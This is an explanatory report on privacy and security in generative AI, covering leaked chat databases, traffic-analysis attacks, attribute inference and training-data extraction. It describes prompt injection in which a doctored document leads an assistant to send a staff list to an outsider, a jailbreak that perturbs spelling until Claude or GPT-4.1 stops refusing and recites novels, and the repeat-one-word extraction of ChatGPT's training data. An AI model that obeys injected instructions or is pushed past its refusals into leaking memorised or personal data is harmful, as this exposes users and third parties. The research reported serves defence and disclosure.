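# Data leaks, adversarial attacks and watermarking in generative AI

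## How generative models can leak, be attacked and be marked

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video resembling the material their developers trained them on. The best known are large language models, which write text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and diffusion models, which make pictures. Their security raises three separate questions. The first is who can learn the data that people type into a model or that a developer used to build it. The second is who controls what the model writes or does, which could be its developer, its user, or a stranger who planted a sentence on a web page. The third is whether a machine made a given text or picture, and which machine. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others; for example, a chatbot that never reveals its training data may still follow instructions from a hostile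 email.

### Training and sampling

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model consists of weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this in the same way whether the text illustrates a rule of English or contains someone's phone number. Ordinary training can therefore cause memorisation, in which a model retains specific training examples closely enough to reproduce them, even without an attacker.

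Fine-tuning follows and uses far less data, a few hundred to a few thousand examples according to *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024). It adapts the model to a task, and developers also use it to train a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes how OpenAI did this for its early model InstructGPT. People wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate, then compared alternative answers, and a further round of training rewarded outputs like those they had preferred.

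Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens when the finished model writes. The model starts from its context, which is everything available to it at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents that the system has fetched, and the tokens already written. From this it computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$:

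$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In a toy example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a model continues "The dog chased" with one of three tokens, "cat", "ball" or "car", whose logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.864 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.502 at 2. The program then usually samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again.

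Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of 20 tokens, so a model that reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Software can also steer the random draw in this loop slightly without spoiling the text. This makes it possible to add a watermark, a signal in the generated content itself that a detector can find.

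To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to pictures step by step until only static remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and this repeats many times while a text prompt steers the estimates towards, say, a harbour at dusk. The randomness in the result comes mainly from the starting static. The training sets are again enormous (Yan and colleagues count two billion examples for the image model Stable Diffusion), and a diffusion model can memorise pictures as a language model memorises text.

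### Where one piece of data can escape

Suppose a clinic once put a nurse's name and mobile number on its website. A crawler copies the page into an archive, and a developer uses the archive for pre-training. If the model memorises the number, somebody may recover it by extraction, which means getting a model to output memorised training data. Such archives also hold more sensitive data than phone numbers. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a count of roughly 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. The likelihood of extraction depends heavily on how often the text appears in the training data. Mireshghallah and Li consider the danger from pre-training overrated, above all for text that occurs fewer than four times.

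They worry more about fine-tuning. Suppose the clinic now fine-tunes a model on its staff correspondence, which includes the number. The dataset is small and the training passes over it several times, and they cite work in which memorisation rose from 0–5% to 60–75%. Even if nobody can extract the text, an attacker may be able to tell from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. This is fairly harmless for a phone number, but for a record in a file of psychiatric patients, it would reveal that the person was a patient.

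The number can also leak without any model being trained on it. If a colleague pastes it into a chatbot while drafting a rota, the chatbot's provider receives it, just as ChatGPT's provider received company data from Samsung staff. The number can also leak from a document that the clinic's assistant can search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds relevant documents and adds their text to the model's context. If that component ignores access permissions, anyone who asks can get the number. The retrieved text can also do harm because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. A doctored document could cause the assistant to send the staff list to an outsider.

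The provider keeps a log of the conversation. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic's policy as of September 2025 was to keep consumer chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user had opted out of training. A US court order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. Finally, the output crosses a network, where encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. The output may also go to a tool that sends email, or become available at a public link if the user presses "share".

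No single defence covers this route. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) give two examples in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. Protection against memorisation doesn't fix a search component with excessive permissions, and access rules for documents don't protect a password that a developer wrote into the model's standing instructions.

### Passive leaks and active attacks

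The survey by Yan and colleagues sorts these threats by what the adversary does. In a passive leak, someone collects or observes exposed data without manipulating the model. In an active leak, an adversary causes the exposure by querying or manipulating the model.

On the passive side the survey lists sensitive queries, in which users type in their own medical or financial details; contextual leakage, in which harmless questions about nearby landmarks add up to a home address; and preference leakage, in which a service infers a user's tastes from the conversation. The active side is longer:

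- **Backdoors.** A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The usual way to plant one is poisoning, that is, placing harmful examples in training data to change what the trained model does. It belongs among privacy threats because the trigger can release confidential material that the model is handling.
- **Membership inference**, as in the case of the patient file.
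- **Model inversion**, the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs or internal numbers. Yan and colleagues count extraction here.
- **Attribute inference**, which derives traits such as age, ethnicity or location.
- **Model stealing**, which reproduces the model itself from its answers. A common means is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, a technique that developers also use quite legitimately on their own models.

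Of the 33 papers on privacy threats that Yan and colleagues collected, 28 dealt with active attacks and five with passive leakage.

The division between leaks and attacks is clear when an employee pastes in a secret or an adversary poisons a training set, but many cases in between fit it badly. Yan and colleagues' survey cites one experiment under both contextual leakage and attribute inference attacks. In that experiment, Staab and others gave language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had them guess the writers' personal traits. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Both placements are defensible because the Reddit users revealed the information unprompted, but someone had to put their comments into a model and ask it to infer their traits.

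The network observer is even harder to classify. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses side channels, through which an adversary learns a secret from indirect signs such as timing or size. Someone who records encrypted packets and works out the conversation from their lengths plainly intends an attack, but only collects data passively, without sending the model anything or changing anything. In a closely related technique, the adversary takes an active part by submitting their own prompts and timing the replies. A fast reply can mean that another customer's prompt with the same opening is still in the provider's cache.

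Some leaks happen without anyone attacking or collecting data. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts an email to John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other companies about a job.

Other papers distinguish leakage from attacks differently. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two, but it classes exposure through fine-tuning as leakage and sorts attacks by whether they target the model, the data or the users. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) uses "passive" and "active" for two settings in which a model can leak secrets from its context. In the passive setting, the model refuses to reveal a secret outright but leaks it through its other output, while in the active setting an adversary optimises against the defences.

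Mireshghallah and Li sort incidents into five types based on whose data came out, who saw it and what part the model played, rather than on the adversary's conduct. They also used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 AI privacy papers published from 2016 to 2025 into the same five types.

| Incident | Who sees the data | The model's part | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reproduces training data | Ordinary or malicious users, bystanders | Data store | 48.4% |
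| Whole chats escape through a compromised provider or uninformed consent | Bystanders, courts, malicious outsiders | Not directly involved | 43.6% |
| Chats or fetched documents escape through a system's inputs and outputs | Malicious outsiders | Autonomous agent | 2.0% |
| Someone infers personal traits from innocuous material | Malicious users | Inference engine | 5.8% |
| Someone gathers scattered public facts about a person | Malicious users | Search engine | 0.2% |

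This scheme includes viewers who are neither attackers nor bystanders, such as a court that obtains chat logs. Side channels are an awkward fit for the second row, which also holds data breaches and privacy policies, since packet lengths reveal something only because the model writes token by token. The shares also need careful interpretation, because the first row includes work on model theft and the second includes a large body of cryptography. Even so, agents and the gathering of public facts together make up only 2.2%.

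The older distinction is still useful for choosing defences. Training a model to refuse hostile requests cannot stop a passive leak, because the model never receives a hostile request. The remedies for passive leaks are collecting less data, deleting it sooner and disguising the traffic.

### Threat models

Whether a defence works depends on whom it has to withstand. A threat model writes this down as the adversary's goal, knowledge and access.

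Attacks on secrecy aim to obtain data or a copy of the model, while attacks on control aim to make the model misbehave. For attacks on control, it also matters who is attacking. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, whereas in prompt injection the user is often the victim. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the two overlap, since an injected instruction can itself contain a jailbreak.

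An adversary may try to strip a watermark from machine-made content so that it passes as human work, or forge one so that content the watermarked model did not produce tests as if it had. Provenance metadata, a signed record attached to a file that says how the file was made or changed, is easier to remove, because anyone can save a copy without it. Watermark detection is a statistical test, so its usefulness depends on its false positive rate, the share of negative cases, such as human-written texts, that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students. Membership inference should also be judged by its false positive rate.

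Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume almost none, with grey-box attacks in between. They also list four kinds of access that attackers of generative models may have: control of some training data, the ability to send queries, control of documents that the model will later process, and control of the model itself.

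In nearly all the evidence on leaks and attacks, it matters whether an attacker has the model's weights or sees only its outputs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private and sell access through an interface. Outsiders can send prompts and read answers, sometimes with token probabilities, and the company can limit, log and block their queries. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, publish the weights. Anyone can then compute exactly how a change of input would alter each logit, make unlimited attempts unobserved, and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Some attacks require access to weights. For example, Du and colleagues describe a method for identifying the data used to fine-tune a model by comparing its weights with those of the original model. But people who download a model control only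 their own copy. To change the model other people use, an adversary must tamper with its training data, its supply chain or the documents it processes.

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) applies a threat model to a defence called Whiteout, which is meant to stop a model from disclosing a personal detail, such as a home address, after the person concerned has asked for this. The basic attacker can only send queries and does not know that the protection exists. A stronger attacker knows how it works, can read or modify the weights, and may already have part of the answer. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The threat model explicitly excludes an attacker who knows the person's neighbour and asks for the neighbour's address instead.

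Results against the basic attacker alone would mean little. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers studying adversarial inputs have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke.

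## Private chats exposed by apps, users and network traffic

Private conversations with a chatbot can leak without anyone attacking the model. The text passes through an app, a company's storage and a network, and the user or the company may also share it. Most of these exposures are passive leaks.

### The open database behind Chat & Ask AI

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app from the Turkish company Codeway, with a claimed 50 million or more users. The app is a wrapper, which means it passes users' questions to other companies' models and shows them the answers. Users can choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each conversation reaches at least two companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model and Codeway keeps a copy of the chat so that the user can return to it later. The model's provider has no control over Codeway's copy, even if it guards its own records well.

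Codeway kept that copy in Firebase, a Google service that gives app developers a database and file storage. The developer has to set rules for who can read what. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the common mistake of leaving these rules set to public, which lets anyone who knows the project's web address read, change or delete the data without logging in. The original report, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, gives a slightly different account, in which anyone could easily make themselves an "authenticated" user and reach the storage.

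An independent researcher who goes by Harry found the vulnerability. He told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and had extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. The files contained complete chat histories with the time of each chat, the user's name for the chatbot and the model they had chosen. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. The totals are Harry's own, and Firehound, his public register of leaky apps, listed different ones. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* reported 406 million records from over 18 million users. Some records may not be messages, which could explain the higher record count but not the lower user count.

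According to the Russian security magazine Xakep, Harry told Codeway about the fault on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed it in all its apps within hours. The fix could not protect any data that had already been copied.

Harry's scanning tool found the same fault in 103 of 200 iOS apps, but heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* points out that Firehound's criteria for choosing apps are unclear, so the rate can't be generalized to all apps. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, the researcher MrBruh reported that only 11,126 of 1.5 million Android apps, about 0.7%, exposed personal data. AI apps may be worse than average, or Harry may have chosen apps he expected to have the fault. The Android apps still exposed 1.43 billion user records, and finding such records takes little skill. Dan Guido, head of the security company Trail of Bits, said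 that his staff had built a scanner for such faults in 30 minutes with Claude's help.

### The 302.ai files

A similar mistake on another cloud service exposed customer data from 302.ai, which sells access to many companies' models through one account and is developed by the Hong Kong company Univerads Technology. On 2 August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone could open one of its storage containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The container held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Most of the data was images, video and sound, but there were also over 144,000 chat logs and more than 26,000 archives of conversation data. Some logs included birth dates and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves.

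The customers included businesses. The researchers found logs from a customer-support chatbot belonging to a well-known maker of sex dolls. People who wrote to that chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai, so they could not judge whether to trust it.

302.ai exposed fewer chats than Codeway, based on counts so far, but left them exposed for longer. Cybernews reported the exposure on 11 August, and it was closed four weeks later, on 8 September. Its researchers have no evidence that malicious actors accessed or downloaded the files, but outsiders cannot normally see who else has visited a storage container. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* lists several unknowns, including how long the files had been open before August and whether anyone found them before Cybernews or copied them. Univerads' access records might answer some of these questions, if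 it kept any, but the company had not responded to Cybernews' questions when the article appeared.

### Users who pass chats on and companies that sell them

In 2023, Samsung employees pasted company data, including source code, into ChatGPT to get help with their work. This disclosed the data to an outside company without any break-in.

Some users have published their chats by accident. When somebody shares a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. In the summer of 2025, many of these pages appeared in search results. OpenAI had let users make shared chats discoverable, an option it then withdrew. Malwarebytes still advises people not to share conversations unless they have to, because sharing can make them searchable.

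Even chats that a user never shares can pass to another company if the one storing them fails. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it announced the sale of its app and business to a new company, Smirks and Pangs. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported a total bid of $32 million, including non-cash parts. The buyer would also get adult users' chat histories. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), these chats come with profile names and IP addresses, and the states' court filing puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million. Some of the conversations concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

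Forty-two state attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale. They rely partly on Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company wrote that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (IBTimes UK, *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*). But the policy also lets the company disclose information in connection with a sale of its assets (ConductAtlas, *Character.ai Privacy Policy*). The company maintains that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*), since Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and users will keep their characters and histories.

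The company has a case on the wording of its policy, but the states have a stronger argument about what happens to the data after the sale. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI* reports that the states found nothing in the agreement to stop the buyer from reselling the data or to make it honour users' deletion requests. The company's promise not to sell data gives users little protection if it ends when the owner changes.

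Character.AI has excluded the accounts of users under 18 from the transfer. The states count 2.1 million US accounts whose users gave an age under 18 when they registered. If the company relies on those stated ages, it will miss children who lied about their age. A Delaware court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the sale is not final until a judge approves it.

### Inferring personal facts from innocuous text

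Anyone who obtains a chat history can use attribute inference to learn more from it than its author meant to disclose. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a Reddit comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre. The comment contains no name or address that a filter could remove. Other comments might suggest the writer's age or job, and the model can combine these clues.

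In this Reddit study, which covered eight traits, including income, place of birth and relationship status, GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers and took about a 240th of the time. The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with careful human readers, not with what the Reddit users would have said about themselves.

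A more recent study, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o against better answers, the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had stated in labels beside their user names. The researchers first removed comments that gave these facts away directly. With a simple prompt in the style of Staab and colleagues, the model was still right 92.1% of the time. The researchers' own system, GraphProfiler, was less accurate at 84.6%, but it traces each guess to the posts behind it. The median guess about age rested on 2.6% of a user's posts, and about sex on 3.1%. Given only these posts, the model was right 51.9% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number of random posts. This suggests that a few posts carry much of the information, though a good deal remains in the others.

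*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about private chats, as opposed to public Reddit posts. It analyzes the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of all the donated messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

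Zaman and Garimella report the results as F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. For country and gender, most of the signal was already present in the first 5% of a history. The country result needs some caution because some town names may have stayed in the histories. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software also removed place names, but in their methods section they describe using that software only for a separate count of disclosures.

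The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as evidence that a user was a man, and fluent English as evidence that a user was American. It classed half of the women as men, assigned about half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit the stereotypes lose their privacy, while those who don't may be given a false profile that an advertiser or an official could act on.

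A list of traits can also be enough to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a pseudonymous profile and searches the web for the person behind it. They tested it on the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. All of these users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

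A smaller test by the same team used data closer to a leaked chat log. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but nobody could fully confirm these matches.

### Reading a topic from encrypted traffic

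All of this requires the text of a conversation, but an eavesdropper can learn something even without it. Chatbots usually stream their answers, which means that the server sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model has produced it. TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, hardly changes the length of each message:

$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

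Here $C$ is a small constant, so a longer token makes a longer message. The pauses between messages reflect how fast the model is working. An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record both the sizes and the pauses. Answers to similar questions tend to use similar wording, so they produce similar sequences of sizes and pauses, which a classifier can learn to recognize.

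In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this at Microsoft. They chose one target topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They asked each of 28 models every version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to the questions to keep providers from returning cached answers. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded sizes and pauses, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

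Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scored about 50% here. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. For most models, the sizes alone were enough.

A real eavesdropper would be looking for rare conversations among many others, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a stream with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. The table shows some of the projected results.

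| Model | Tokens per message | Score | Projected precision at 20% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
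| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For 17 models, the projected precision is 100% when the classifier catches a fifth of the target conversations. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, Microsoft interprets such results as meaning no false alarms, which goes further than the data allow. The drop from 100% to 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini matches what a single false alarm would cause in a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set. That rate equals about four false alarms in 10,000 conversations, against an average of half a correct hit. A figure of 100% therefore shows only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. If its true false positive rate were one in 5,000, the test would probably still have produced no false alarms, but precision at 20% recall would be about 9%.

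McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading. Their background questions also covered subjects such as rainbows and coding bootcamps, so the study doesn't establish whether a classifier could tell money laundering from tax law. However, accuracy rose with more training data, and an eavesdropper monitoring one person could wait until several conversations were flagged before acting. The study shows convincingly that encrypted traffic carries information about a conversation's topic, but it remains unclear whether that is enough for mass surveillance with few false accusations.

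McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's method, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each message, so the message's size no longer reveals the token's length. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

In a test on GPT-4o mini as hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. This is more plausible than the small drop suggests, because small losses in the score matter a great deal when the target is rare. In the main experiment, before the fix, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model's traffic, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. But this assessment holds for the classifiers in the study, and a better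 one might use the pauses, which padding doesn't change.

### What each defence leaves open

Deleting chats early limits what an open database can expose and what a bankrupt company can sell. Codeway's database held users' complete histories, so a 30-day limit would have removed most of the old material, though it would not have prevented the leak. The 302.ai container was open for at least 37 days, so even with a 30-day limit, someone who visited regularly could have collected everything users wrote in that time and in the month before. A court can also order a company to keep chats, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, and a buyer may ignore deletion requests made before the sale. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, has proposed requiring companies to warn users before transferring their data, so that users can delete it first. Early deletion also cannot protect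 a chat from someone recording the traffic, or remove it from a model that memorised it in training.

Users can also redact messages before sending them. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight personal details so that the user can remove them or make them vaguer. This would have kept some home addresses out of the 302.ai logs, and a similar check on source code might have helped Samsung. Redaction protects much less against inference. Staab and colleagues found that models could still work out many traits after commercial anonymisation tools had processed the text, and the ChatGPT histories suggest the same. Khan and colleagues' findings suggest rewriting the few messages that contain most of the clues, since removing those lowered inference accuracy considerably more than removing random ones. But finding them requires analysing the whole history, preferably without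 sending it to another company. Some questions, such as whether two particular drugs interact, also can't be usefully answered without the details. Redaction also leaves the topic of the answer unchanged, so network traffic may still reveal it.

Providers can also counter traffic analysis without random padding. McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending tokens in groups of five or more, which removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, though GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake messages between the real ones also helps, but it doubles or triples the traffic. Sending messages of uniform size at a constant rate would protect best, but it would greatly increase bandwidth use and delay. Users can switch off streaming where the provider allows it, or use a VPN, which Microsoft recommends as an additional layer of protection. All of these measures protect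 only the connection, so the companies at the other end still receive and store the chat.

Confidential computing can prevent some of these leaks. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the processor whose memory its staff cannot read, and the user's device can check which software is running there before it sends anything. If that software keeps no log, the provider has no chat to leak or sell. Data outside the protected area is still at risk. Codeway's copy of the chats would have been just as exposed even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all used this method. Someone watching the network traffic can also still learn the sizes of the messages unless the provider pads them, and a user can still publish the conversation.

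Running a model on the user's own computer prevents more kinds of leaks than any of the other defenses. No wrapper company or provider receives the chats, and no streamed answer crosses the network for an eavesdropper to record. But the user needs suitable hardware, usually has to accept a weaker model, and must secure the stored chats, including any cloud backups. If the model is connected to email or the web, hidden instructions in a message could make it send data out. Running a model locally also doesn't protect what the user posts elsewhere under a pseudonym, since other people can still use their own models to search those posts for clues about the author.

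## Books and images recovered from trained models

Text that a model has memorised is much harder to delete than a chat log, because the weights do not store it as a separate file. People who can query the model may be able to extract the text. The clearest evidence comes from famous novels, because researchers can compare a model's output with the printed book. Models can memorise phone numbers and medical notes in the same way.

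### Novels from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven were under copyright in the United States and two were in the public domain. The researchers chose most of them because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had heavily memorised them, so the sample is not representative of books in general.

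In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of the book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and told it to continue the original word for word. If a single unbroken run of matching text in the reply covered at least 60% of the rest of the opening, they began the second phase. They repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text, until it refused, it said the book had ended, or the budget ran out.

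Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that resubmits a request with random changes to its spelling and layout until the model complies.

To measure the result, they looked for runs of words that the book and the output shared in the same order. They joined runs that only a few differing words separated, then discarded every block with fewer than 100 matching words. If $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ is the length of the book in words, then

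$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

This measure is conservative because it may miss passages that the model produced in the wrong order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the second phase.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
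| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Even a small share of a novel can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4% comes to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced comes to about 3,700.

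GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers found more memorised text when they started afresh from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each one and usually reported the run that recovered the most text.

The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. No model got past the first phase with it. A single novel is a weak control, but a model is very unlikely to match 100 or more words of a book by chance, let alone 9,000.

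Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, but the paper mentions no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though the researchers don't claim this was because of their findings. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

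The results are hard to reconcile with what developers have told regulators. The Financial Times article *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* (2026) quotes a 2023 letter to the US Copyright Office, in which Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. This is true if a copy means a file that somebody could open, but it is much less convincing when a model returns three quarters of a novel from its opening words.

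### From GPT-2 to Stable Diffusion

The method dates back to work on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated many texts with this model and used membership inference to rank them by how likely each was to come from the training data. They checked 1,800 of the top candidates and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text, including some names and contact details.

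Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. Chatbots had looked safer because their further training teaches them to answer users rather than simply continue a text. But after several hundred repetitions, ChatGPT sometimes switched to unrelated text, some of which was training data. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages. They couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training data, so they counted only passages that matched a large collection of web text for at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, far shorter than the blocks that Ahmed and colleagues later recovered.

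Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied what happens when a model breaks off like this. They gave 500 prompts asking for endless repetition to Llama 2 70B, which stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Before it produced memorised text, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply and stayed high. When it produced only meaningless text, there was usually no such lasting rise. The researchers then searched for inputs that cause this uncertainty, and reached extraction rates of up to 22.2% on the same model without knowing anything about its training data.

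*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) extended extraction to images. Images generated from the same caption normally differ, because each starts from different random noise. If many of them come out almost identical, the model has probably memorised a training image. The researchers generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and looked for such clusters. They found 109 near-copies of training images. This is a tiny proportion, even among the images most likely to be memorised, but some of the copies were photographs of identifiable people.

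In a second test, the researchers covered part of each picture and had a model fill it in. The model reconstructed the missing part more accurately when the picture was in its training set.

### Why some text is easier to extract

Models are more likely to reproduce repeated passages because every copy pushes the weights in the same direction during training, while a sentence that occurs once competes with everything else in the data. The likelihood rises faster than the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that a sequence occurring ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once.

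Repetition can also come from the format of the data. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that book restaurants or hotels. Developers train these bots on every turn of a conversation, so details the customer gave early recur in the examples for later turns. The researchers extracted the bots' records of what customers wanted. In the best case, 67% of the individual details they extracted were real training data, as were 26% of the complete records. These figures rose to 100% and over 70% when the attacker already knew part of a record. The attack needs the bot's token probabilities, which many services hide.

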